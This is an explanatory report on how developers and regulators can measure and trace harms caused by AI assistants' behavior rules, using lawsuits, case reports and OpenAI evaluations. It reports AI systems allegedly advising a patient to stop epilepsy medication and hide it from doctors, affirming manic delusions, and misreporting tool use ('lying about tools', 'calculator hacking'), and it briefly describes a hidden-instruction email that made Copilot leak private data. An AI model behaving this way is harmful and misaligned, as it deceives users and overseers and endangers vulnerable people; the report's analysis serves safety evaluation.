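Regulators sometimes have reports but do not know how many people used a product. Disproportionality analysis then asks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the product's reports. The analyst sorts all reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm under study | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | a | b |
| Other assistants | c | d |

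The reporting odds ratio is:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

Suppose a regulator has 200 complaints about assistant A, 40 of which concern delusions, and 2,000 complaints about other assistants, 100 of which concern delusions. The odds ratio is (40 × 1,900) / (160 × 100), or 4.75, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 7.1. Delusions are overrepresented among the complaints about A, so someone should investigate.

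The ratio does not show that A causes more delusions per user. If A's developer fixed its billing system and 100 billing complaints disappeared, b would fall from 160 to 60 and the ratio would rise to 12.7. If every kind of harm from A doubled, the ratio would stay the same.

The same formula can help compare two rule sets when the reporting rate has changed. In the invented example at the start, better rules halved the harm, but the reporting rate tripled, so complaints rose from 40 to 60 in ten million conversations. Suppose the reporting rate tripled because the report button became easier to find, and complaints about matters the rules do not affect also tripled, from 1,000 to 3,000. Dividing the new share by the old gives (60 / 3,000) / (40 / 1,000), or 0.5, which matches the actual fall in harm. But if the reporting rate tripled because of news stories about suicide, people would have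 no reason to complain more about other matters. Those complaints would stay at 1,000, and the result would be 1.5 even though harm had halved. The comparison works only if whatever changed the reporting rate changed it by the same factor for both kinds of complaint.

### Differences between drugs and assistants

Drug researchers can often count both use and outcomes. For example, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with side effects per 10,000 doses used in an active monitoring study. The statin study used hospital diagnoses to count harm, so the count did not depend on anyone reporting it to the FDA.

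An assistant's developer has better records of exposure than a drug company, because its logs contain every word the assistant wrote, whereas a prescription does not prove that the patient took the pill. The developer can therefore estimate fairly well what share of bad responses users report. It has no diagnoses, so it can estimate much less well what share of the resulting injuries they report. Surveys help with the injuries, and health records could too if users agreed to have them linked to their conversations.

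The 94% under-reporting rate from drug safety should not be applied to assistants. Many of the reports behind that figure come from professionals who know that a patient took a drug and can recognize a side effect. Someone misled by a chatbot may not realize there is anything to report, but a report button takes less effort than a medical form. The overall under-reporting rate for assistants could therefore be higher or lower, and it will almost certainly differ between kinds of harm.

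### Whether a constant reporting rate makes trends safe

Analysts often accept that complaints miss most harm but argue that the trend is still reliable because the same share is missing every year. Mengesha and colleagues argue more carefully that stable biases cancel out in a comparison of two periods if the method of measurement stays fixed. The arithmetic is correct. If people report 2% of harms in both years and complaints halve, then harm has also halved.

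However, people's behavior can change even when the method of measurement stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a harm enters a public database, from being detectable to fitting the database's scope. If the chance of passing each step rises from 70% to 80%, the share of harms in the database rises from 12% to 26%. Trout and colleagues expect individual incidents to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which could lower that share.

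The overall reporting rate can change even when users are as likely as before to report each kind of harm. This happened in the earlier example of wrongful refusals and confirmed false beliefs, where the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.1% because false beliefs, which users rarely report, made up more of the total. A developer therefore needs to track each kind of harm separately over time.

The developer can control some causes of drift. It can keep the report button, the form and the criteria for a valid complaint the same throughout a comparison, and ask a random sample of users the same question every month. If it runs both rule sets in the same weeks and assigns users at random, both groups are exposed to the same news. Even then, the rules can affect reporting, for example if only the new ones make the assistant admit mistakes or mention the report button.

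To check for drift, the developer can track complaints about a problem whose true frequency it knows, such as outages. It can count the affected users from server logs, and complaints per affected user should stay stable across outages of similar length. If that rate doubles, the complaint channel has probably become easier to use. This check would miss changes in reporting caused by publicity about a particular harm, such as suicide.

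Repeating the random sample in each period is a more direct check, but it needs a large sample. Suppose reviewers trace 1,000 harms under each rule set and find that users reported 20 of them each time. The reporting rate looks constant at 2%, but with so few reported cases it could have risen or fallen by a factor of almost 1.9. Complaints would have to fall by nearly half before the developer could conclude that harm had fallen.

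## Tracing a harm to a particular rule

Before blaming a behavior rule for a harm, a reviewer has to establish that the assistant contributed to the harm, and then determine whether the rules, the training or another part of the product caused the bad response. A death that follows a dangerous reply doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because the death may have had another cause or the assistant may have broken a good rule.

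### Whether the assistant contributed

An assistant contributed to a harm if a different response would have prevented, delayed or lessened it. Reviewers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to infer it from what they know about the person.

Bowen Wan had severe epilepsy and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. According to IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'*, her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing the dose to zero over about 25 days and told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose, and her parents sued OpenAI in October.

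The claim requires that ChatGPT's advice led Wan to stop the drug and that stopping led to her death. On the first point, City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she had her own reason to reduce the drug, because she was worried it was affecting her speech before job interviews. But the New York Times, which reviewed her messages, counted at least 158 times when she voiced concern about the reduction. Someone that hesitant might well have stopped tapering if ChatGPT had sent her back to her neurologist.

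On the second link, the medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The complaint cites a drug level about one-fifth of the lower end of the usual range, which supports the claim that she had cut her dose. But NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice* notes that stopping medication does not always lead to this kind of death, which can also happen to people who take their medicine.

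Here is how the links combine for a different user, using invented figures. Suppose 10 in 10,000 similar patients would die within a few months while taking a medicine, and 30 in 10,000 after stopping it. Stopping then accounts for 20 of the 30 deaths, or 67%. If a quarter of the users who stopped on an assistant's advice would have stopped anyway, the chance that any one of those who died would have survived those months without the advice is 0.75 × 67%, or 50%. This assumes that the users who would have stopped anyway face the same risks as the others. Reviewers can rarely supply these numbers for a real person, but when they disagree, they can at least identify which link they disagree about.

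### Prior illness and other influences

A user's earlier illness does not rule out a contribution from the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's flattery and factual errors to produce delusional thinking. If they are right, the illness and the chatbot are both causes, and both may have been necessary. The evidence is still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six conceptual and one that tested chatbots on simulated users.

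The order of events can rule out some explanations. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. This heavy use cannot explain why he fell ill, although it may have hindered his recovery. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before her parents took her to hospital, early enough for the chatbot to have contributed to her condition. But she also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness.

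LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account of a police investigation that found no history of mental illness and named philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor in the boy's suicide. The lack of a known history makes mental illness a less likely explanation, but illness can go undiagnosed, and a teenager may have troubles that neither his family nor the police know about.

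Each kind of record answers only part of the causal question.

| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the assistant wrote, and whether the user or the assistant first raised a dangerous idea | Whether the user acted on the reply, and what the user would have done without it |
| Medical record | The diagnosis, the order of symptoms, drug levels and rival causes | Why the patient made a particular choice |
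| Court finding | Whether the evidence met a legal standard | How strong the effect was, and which behavior rule was at fault |

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a verdict can leave considerable doubt. The verdict can also depend on legal defenses. After the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, his parents sued OpenAI, which argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If a court accepted that defense, OpenAI could win even if ChatGPT's replies had played a part. A settlement establishes nothing about cause, and no court has ruled in Wan's case.

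### From a bad response to its cause

If the assistant probably contributed, the reviewer can check the case against six possible findings.

| Finding | What to suspect | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the situation | A gap in the rule set | The rules mention self-harm but not mania, and the assistant helps a manic user spend his savings |
| A rule covered it, and the assistant followed the rule | The rule | A rule requires neutral answers about drugs, and a user overdoses after getting one |
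| A rule covered it, and the assistant broke the rule | Training or enforcement | The assistant gives a suicidal user the information that the rule forbids |
| Two rules conflicted | The priority between them | A rule to be supportive pulls against a rule to question delusions |
| The assistant misread the facts | Its ability to recognize the situation | It takes a real suicide plan for part of a novel |
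| The product defeated the rule | Memory, session length or the system prompt | A stored memory presents a delusion as a fact in every new chat |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives at the start of each conversation. A flaw in it can affect many users at once, even if the behavior rules are sound.

A reviewer who finds that an assistant broke a rule should also find out why. An assistant might break the self-harm rule because it mistook a real plan for fiction, or because its safeguards weakened after hundreds of messages. In either case, more training on short, obvious examples might not help.

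If a rule required the assistant's harmful response, the rule helped to cause the harm. If the rule only allowed the response, the assistant could have given a safer answer without breaking the rule, so training may also be partly responsible.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. This can settle a clash between a hard rule and a user's request. It helps less when two rules have the same authority, and their wording then has to show which matters more.

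The same case can fit two findings, as the lawsuit over Sam Nelson's fatal overdose shows. His parents blame ChatGPT's advice for his death. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, their complaint alleges that the Model Spec included an instruction to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, which would mean that the assistant followed a bad rule. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the complaint also describes the personally tailored medical advice as contrary to OpenAI's own terms or rules, which would mean that the assistant broke a rule. Both could be true of different replies, since general information about a drug may have followed the first rule while a suggested combination for one user broke another. Reviewers should therefore code individual replies before they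 code the case.

Lawyers for Wan's parents object instead to the rank of the guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In the Model Spec, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule, while the guidance on medical advice has less authority. Under the October 2025 text of that guidance, the assistant should give information but not definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, so a day-by-day schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug would break it.

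The rule's lower rank directly explains the failure only if an instruction in Wan's conversations overrode the rule. If none did, the rule was in force and the assistant broke it, so the fault more likely lies in training or enforcement. A hard rule might still have helped if OpenAI trains its models more strictly on hard rules, but establishing that would require evidence about its training.

### A case of mania under two rule texts

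*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on both medical records and a transcript. The patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and he talked at length with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him he "might be a prototype for what's next". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and recommended supplements.

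The answer to the first causal question depends on which harm the reviewer means. Shah and Morrin call any contribution by ChatGPT to the patient's manic episode speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause. His refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department is easier to connect to ChatGPT, because he cited a chatbot's advice and the transcript contains that advice. But he accepted olanzapine once he was admitted. He then stopped taking it during a later hospital stay, when his care plan already restricted his use of chatbots, so he may have had his own reasons to dislike it.

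His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to his illness. The hospital restricted his chatbot use, but it also gave him olanzapine, sleeping pills and therapy, and he was no longer taking the other drugs.

To answer the second question, the reviewer needs the date of the conversations, which the case report does not give. OpenAI published at least three versions of the Model Spec in 2025, dated February 12, April 11 and October 27. The February version has a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm" that does not mention delusions or mania. The October version of the rule covers both. In one of the new examples, which is close to this case, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for next-day flights to Iceland, and an assistant that eagerly lists them breaks the rule.

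| What ChatGPT did | Under the February 2025 text | Under the October 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed grandiose beliefs | Covered only indirectly, by rules against flattery and unrealistic reassurance | Broke the rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs |
| Played down the possibility of mania | Probably broke the ban on unrealistic reassurance | Also failed to respond safely to signs of mania |
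| Discouraged a prescribed drug and recommended supplements | Broke the rules on medical advice and specific treatments | Broke the same rules |
| Advised him to sleep and not to leave his job unplanned | Followed the rules | Followed the rules |

The medical advice broke a rule under both texts, so the reviewer should suspect training or enforcement. A reviewer using the February text would also record that the rules only partly covered the grandiose beliefs, a gap OpenAI later closed.

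The other findings are possible too. When the man asked what mania was, ChatGPT told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, but that he was checking in and wanted care. It treated his question as a sign of health, which suggests it misread his condition. The February rules called for warmth and understanding without explaining how to combine this with doubt about a user's beliefs. The October text resolves that conflict by having the assistant affirm the user's emotions but not their beliefs.

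The product may also have contributed, but the transcript cannot show whether it did. Shah and Morrin found no request for an especially supportive tone in the transcript, but note that the patient may have made one in another chat they did not have. He later put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other professional. The failure therefore looks avoidable, but the comparison does not identify its cause, because the second model differed from GPT-4o and may not have had the long conversation before the prompt.

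### Records a review needs

Public accounts rarely contain enough information to decide between these findings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need when an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a web browser, causes harm. The paper sorts causes into three groups: system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as unclear tasks and misleading web pages; and cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Like the six findings above, these groups overlap, and one incident can involve all three.

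Most of the records they ask for would also help with a chatbot. The table below adapts their list to behavior rules and adds the rule text.

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Rule text, with the dates it was in force | Whether a rule covered the situation |
| Full conversation, with times | Whether the assistant followed the rule, and whether the session was unusually long |
| System prompt and stored memories | Whether the product defeated the rule |
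| Output of safety filters | Whether enforcement failed |
| The model's written reasoning, if it produced any | Whether it misread the facts or weighed two rules against each other |
| Web pages and other tool results | Whether it relied on false information or hidden instructions |
| Change logs | Whether an update came shortly before the failure |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether investigators can reproduce the response |

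Tracing a harm to a particular rule can require access to the system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. An outsider could not have confirmed that cause from the conversations alone.

Without internal records, the cause of even a well-understood failure can remain unclear. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Only in the second case would the model have broken a rule rather than misread its input. The model's written reasoning might help, but it does not always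 reflect how the model reached its answer.

Records may also be deleted before an investigation begins. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policy. Under such a policy, records of a harm that no rule covered and no classifier looked for are more likely to be deleted before anyone complains than records of flagged conversations. They suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation becomes necessary, and keeping logs longer in riskier settings. They acknowledge that this has to be balanced against privacy.

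### Coding a set of cases

One case can expose a faulty rule. To learn which causes recur, a developer needs to code many cases in the same way.

Reviewers should use the rule text in force on the day of the response. They should also record when the developer trained the model, because a model may stay in use after the rules change. GPT-4o, for example, launched in May 2024 and was still in ChatGPT after OpenAI revised its rules in October 2025. If it broke the new rule on mania, it may have done so because OpenAI never trained it on that rule.

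As with complaints, two reviewers should code each case independently. They should judge whether a reply broke a rule without knowing what happened to the user, since a reply looks worse to someone who knows that the user died. A separate reviewer with medical training can use the outcome and the medical record to assess whether the assistant contributed to the harm.

The form should allow "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" for each of the six findings. Reviewers who have to choose a single cause will tend to pick the most visible one, usually the broken rule. If they can choose several, the percentages will add up to more than 100%, but that is a minor drawback. The "cannot tell" option keeps a missing system prompt from being counted as evidence that the product worked properly.

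*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* shows one way to develop the codes. The researchers started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28 over three rounds, each time comparing human labels with a language model's and rewriting unclear definitions. Each code came with up to 12 examples that did or did not fit. The language model then labeled 391,562 messages, seeing only the three messages before each one. That context is enough to recognize a claim that the chatbot is sentient, but not to judge whether a rule failed because the conversation had gone on for weeks.

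Agreement between reviewers should be reported for each finding, with a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure for two reviewers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 cases for a gap in the rules. Both say yes in 4 cases and no in 88, and each says yes alone in another 4. They agree in 92% of cases, but kappa is only 0.46 because each said yes in just 8 cases, so chance alone would produce about 85% agreement.

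In the study of chat logs, the researchers' agreement with one another about what a message contained was 0.613, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people. Their agreement with the language model was 0.566, measured by Cohen's kappa. Reviewers will probably agree less about why a rule failed, because they have to infer the cause.

### OpenAI's before-and-after result

Developers also try to judge rules from overall trends, without tracing individual cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that the GPT-5 update described earlier had made responses that fell short of its desired behavior 65% to 80% less common.

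| Topic | Fall in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliance in automated tests, August's GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% |

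The clinicians' figures come from deliberately difficult conversations and compare the update with an older model, GPT-4o, so they don't directly check OpenAI's estimates for live traffic. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement fair but does not publish the figures needed to calculate kappa.

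The result is good evidence that ChatGPT's responses improved by OpenAI's standards, but it isn't evidence that new rules caused the improvement, because several things changed at around the same time. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, retrained the model, routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI links the 65% fall to the improved model and additional safeguards together.

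Routing alone can have a large effect on how often an assistant fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model handles 400 of 1,000 risky conversations and fails in 20% of them, while a newer model handles the other 600 and fails in 5%. Together they fail in 110. If the newer model handled all 1,000 and still failed in 5%, there would be 50 failures, a drop of about 55% without a change to any rule or model. OpenAI's figures may include little of this effect, since they use August's GPT-5 as the baseline, but OpenAI does not explain how it counted rerouted conversations.

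The clinicians graded responses, so hotlines and break reminders outside the responses should not have affected their results. But GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 differ in much more than the rules behind them.

The dates make it even harder to attribute the results to the published text. OpenAI dated the revised Model Spec October 27, the day it announced the results, but a model in its test of long conversations is labeled "oct-3". Earlier drafts may have guided the training, and OpenAI says the revision made longstanding goals more explicit. OpenAI measured compliance against detailed internal guides it calls taxonomies, so the scores don't measure how well the model followed the Model Spec's wording. Isolating the effect of the text would require a comparison in which only the text differs, such as a randomized trial or a replay of the same conversations.

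### When the rule itself is wrong

A compliance score uses the rule as the standard of correctness, so it cannot reveal that the rule is harmful. Suppose a rule requires the assistant to open every reply to a distressed user with a crisis line number, and some users feel dismissed and stop seeking help. Suppose also that 3% of replies that follow the rule lead to harm, compared with 2% of those that do not. If compliance rises from 60% to 95%, the compliance report will show a large improvement, but the number of harmed users per 1,000 will rise from 26 to 29.5.

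Independent tests have the same limit if they adopt the developer's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used AI models to judge the responses. It found signs that the wording of some rules may not express what the developers intended. Such a test can therefore expose an unclear rule, but it could miss a clear, harmful one, because the models would follow the rule and the judges would agree that they had.

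Clinicians can object to a rule from their own experience, which makes their grades more independent. At OpenAI, however, clinicians also wrote ideal responses and outside experts reviewed the company's definitions, so the rules and the grades may reflect some of the same assumptions. Even an independent clinician is predicting a response's effect on someone rather than observing it.

Outcome evidence has to come from what happens to people afterwards, as recorded in follow-up surveys or linked health records. For a rule on suicide, users could be asked whether they had harmed themselves or reached someone who could help. For a rule on medication, they could be asked whether they had changed a dose without consulting a doctor. The developer should choose these outcomes without reference to the rule, because an outcome such as "the user saw a hotline number" would only measure compliance again.

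A rule is doubtful if people whose assistant followed it fare no better than similar people whose assistant did not. A fair comparison is hard because assistants may break the rule more often in long conversations with the most unwell users. Those users would tend to do worse whatever the assistant told them, which could make a useless rule look protective.

Randomized trials of therapy chatbots avoid this problem and measure symptoms directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly compared with people on a waiting list. That trial tested access to a chatbot rather than a particular rule, so a developer would have to measure the same kind of outcome under two versions of a rule. Because suicide attempts are rare, the developer would probably have to use more common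 outcomes, such as whether a user told a friend or doctor about suicidal thoughts, and would need separate evidence that these outcomes lead to less harm.

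## Comparing two sets of rules and estimating prevented harm

An effective behavior rule prevents the harms that would have shown it was needed. Suppose a developer forbids its assistant to give suicidal users information about lethal methods, and over the next year finds two deaths to which the assistant contributed. The rule prevented 98 deaths if there would have been 100 without it, but none if there would have been two anyway. The developer's records would be the same in both cases, so a low count doesn't show whether the rule was effective or unnecessary.

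Prevented harm is a difference between two conditions:

prevented harm = (harm rate without the rule − harm rate with the rule) × amount of use

For any group of users at any time, the developer can observe the harm rate with the rule or without it, but not both. It has to estimate the other rate, the counterfactual, by comparison with other users, other periods or other conversations. It also has to define "without the rule", because a new rule set that prevents a great deal of harm compared with having no rules may prevent hardly any compared with the rule set it replaced.

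### Assigning users at random

The most reliable way to compare two sets of rules is to randomly assign half of users to each set during the same weeks. Apart from chance differences, both groups will then have similar shares of vulnerable users and difficult topics, and similar exposure to news stories. The developer should assign users rather than conversations, because an assistant's memory and a user's habits carry over from one chat to the next. It should also follow up with users who leave, because if strict rules drive the most distressed people to another chatbot, the remaining users will look healthier even if the rules helped nobody.

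Developers often run such tests, but they tend to measure user ratings and usage, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured effects on people. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for 5- to 10-minute conversations every weekday over four weeks.

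Some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They would expect one additional person to show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. If that difference held for 100,000 similar users, a rule that replaced the relationship-seeking version with the relationship-avoiding one would prevent about 4,300 cases.

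It is less clear whether those cases count as harm, because the pattern is not a diagnosis. The warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, and the 95% interval ruled out all but very small effects. A developer using that measure would conclude that the rule prevented no harm.

A trial can also be too short. After a month of use, interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale among people with the warm versions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and researchers found no significant effect on this interest a month later. A one-session test of a rule about companionship would probably have missed the problem.

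### Staggering the release

A developer that intends to give everyone the new rules can still estimate their effect by randomizing the order in which users get them. It might move a quarter of its users to the new rules each month and compare them with the users still waiting. Both groups see the same news during the comparison, and nobody goes without the new rules for long.

The comparison fails if the order is not random, for example if paying customers go first. It also misses harms that take longer to develop than the delay between groups, and it ends when the last group switches. The GPT-4o rollout of April 2025 took about a day, which is far too short to detect harms such as growing dependence.

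### Before and after, with an unaffected group

When all of a product's users get new rules at once, the developer can compare the change among them with the change in a group that kept the old rules. In an invented example, bad responses fall from 100 to 60 per 1,000 risky conversations in a product with new rules. In a sister product whose rules stayed the same, they fall from 100 to 80, perhaps because both products received a better model. From a before-and-after comparison alone, the developer would estimate that the rules prevented 40 bad responses per 1,000 risky conversations. Subtracting the sister product's fall of 20 reduces that estimate to 20. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates from live traffic did not include such a comparison group.

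This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the rules had stayed the same. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more plausible if the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months. The result can depend on which comparison group is used. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), people who used AI companions began posting on Reddit significantly more often relative to one comparison group, but not relative to another.

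Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, used a related design to study what happens when companies change or withdraw AI companions. They listed 30 such changes, 15 of them made at least partly for safety or legal reasons, such as Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for users under 18. For 19 of the 30, they analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to predict what would have happened without the change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes took effect.

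A safety rule can therefore cause distress, which an estimate of prevented harm should subtract. The size of the rise is hard to generalize. Apart from changes that cut off access to the companion entirely, the study included only changes that users had reacted badly to, so the average leaves out changes that users accepted calmly. Reddit posts also capture the harm a restriction causes much better than the harm it prevents. A teenager may post about losing a companion that same evening, but would have no reason to post about a harmful conversation that the restriction prevented months later.

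### Cases just above and below a threshold

Safety classifiers create a natural comparison, because cases scoring slightly above a threshold trigger an action and cases scoring slightly below it do not, though the two groups are otherwise nearly alike. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this comparison, called regression discontinuity, to study 412 million Facebook comments. The platform's classifier for violence and incitement had two thresholds. Facebook hid comments above the lower threshold from the default view, and it deleted comments above the higher one and warned their writers.

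The threshold did not settle every case, since user reports and other systems also affected what Facebook deleted. The researchers therefore used a ratio:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if later violations drop by 0.05 per user at the threshold while the share deleted rises by 25 percentage points, deletion prevents 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 violations per user.

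Among people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

The developer of an assistant could use the same method for a helpline banner by comparing what users write after scoring just above and just below the banner's threshold. The result would apply only near that threshold, not to users in the most obvious danger, whose scores are much higher. It would also be misleading if something else changed at the same score, such as a switch to a different model. On Facebook, the method compared deleting a comment with hiding it, rather than with leaving it alone, so it may have understated the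 benefit of deletion.

### Logs of blocked replies

A log of blocked replies looks like a direct record of prevented harm, but most of the estimate comes from outside the log:

prevented harms = blocked replies × precision × P(harm if delivered) × P(user does not get the same reply another way)

Suppose a filter blocked 10,000 replies with 15% precision, meaning that 1,500 of them were harmful. If each of those had a 20% chance of leading to harm, and two-thirds of the users gave up after being blocked, the filter prevented 200 harms. Reviewers can measure the precision by reading blocked replies, but the chance of harm is largely a guess. If it is 2%, the filter prevented only 20 harms. The other 8,500 blocked replies were harmless, and users may have needed some of them.

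Such logs are particularly misleading about behavior rules. An assistant that follows a good rule does not draft the dangerous reply, so the filter has less to block. A developer who counted blocked replies as prevented harm would see the count fall as the rule improved. Near misses have a similar weakness. A user may write that the assistant talked them out of an overdose, which is valuable evidence about that conversation, but users it failed to help may never write again.

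### When withholding a protection is unacceptable

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided a randomized trial because leaving some users unmoderated would expose other people to harmful content, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. Both reasons apply to assistants. If a developer randomly switched off a rule against helping stalkers, the people at risk would include victims who had never agreed to take part.

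Medical researchers usually require uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, called equipoise, before running a randomized trial. By that standard, a developer should not withhold crisis information from a random half of suicidal users to measure the effect on deaths. It could reasonably compare two ways of offering help if clinicians considered both safe and disagreed about which works better. Trials are also easier to justify when the possible harm is mild and reversible, and when participants can consent. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and participants' informed consent, and monitored their welfare throughout.

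An untested rule may itself do harm, so giving it to everyone is not always the cautious choice. When it would be wrong to run a trial, a developer can still stagger the release, use simulated users, or replay old conversations without showing anyone the new replies.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

OpenAI has tested replay as a way to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

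The researchers picked a random user message from a conversation with the previous model and discarded everything after it. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and deception, such as lying about tools. After the release, the researchers graded live traffic the same way to see how accurate the forecast had been. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results, while those for earlier releases were retrospective.

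The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI compared it with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts, across nine categories of forbidden content and three model changes. In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the live rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Four of the 13 were for GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly.

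The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered a test against the very simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

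The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies. The previous model's rate is also the forecast of no change.

| Misbehavior | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
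| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21. For the three categories closest to the rules on mental distress, the forecast of no change was also more accurate than the simulation. Two of these behaviors were rare, so chance may explain part of the error in predicting them, but emotional reliance more than doubled and the simulation did not predict the increase.

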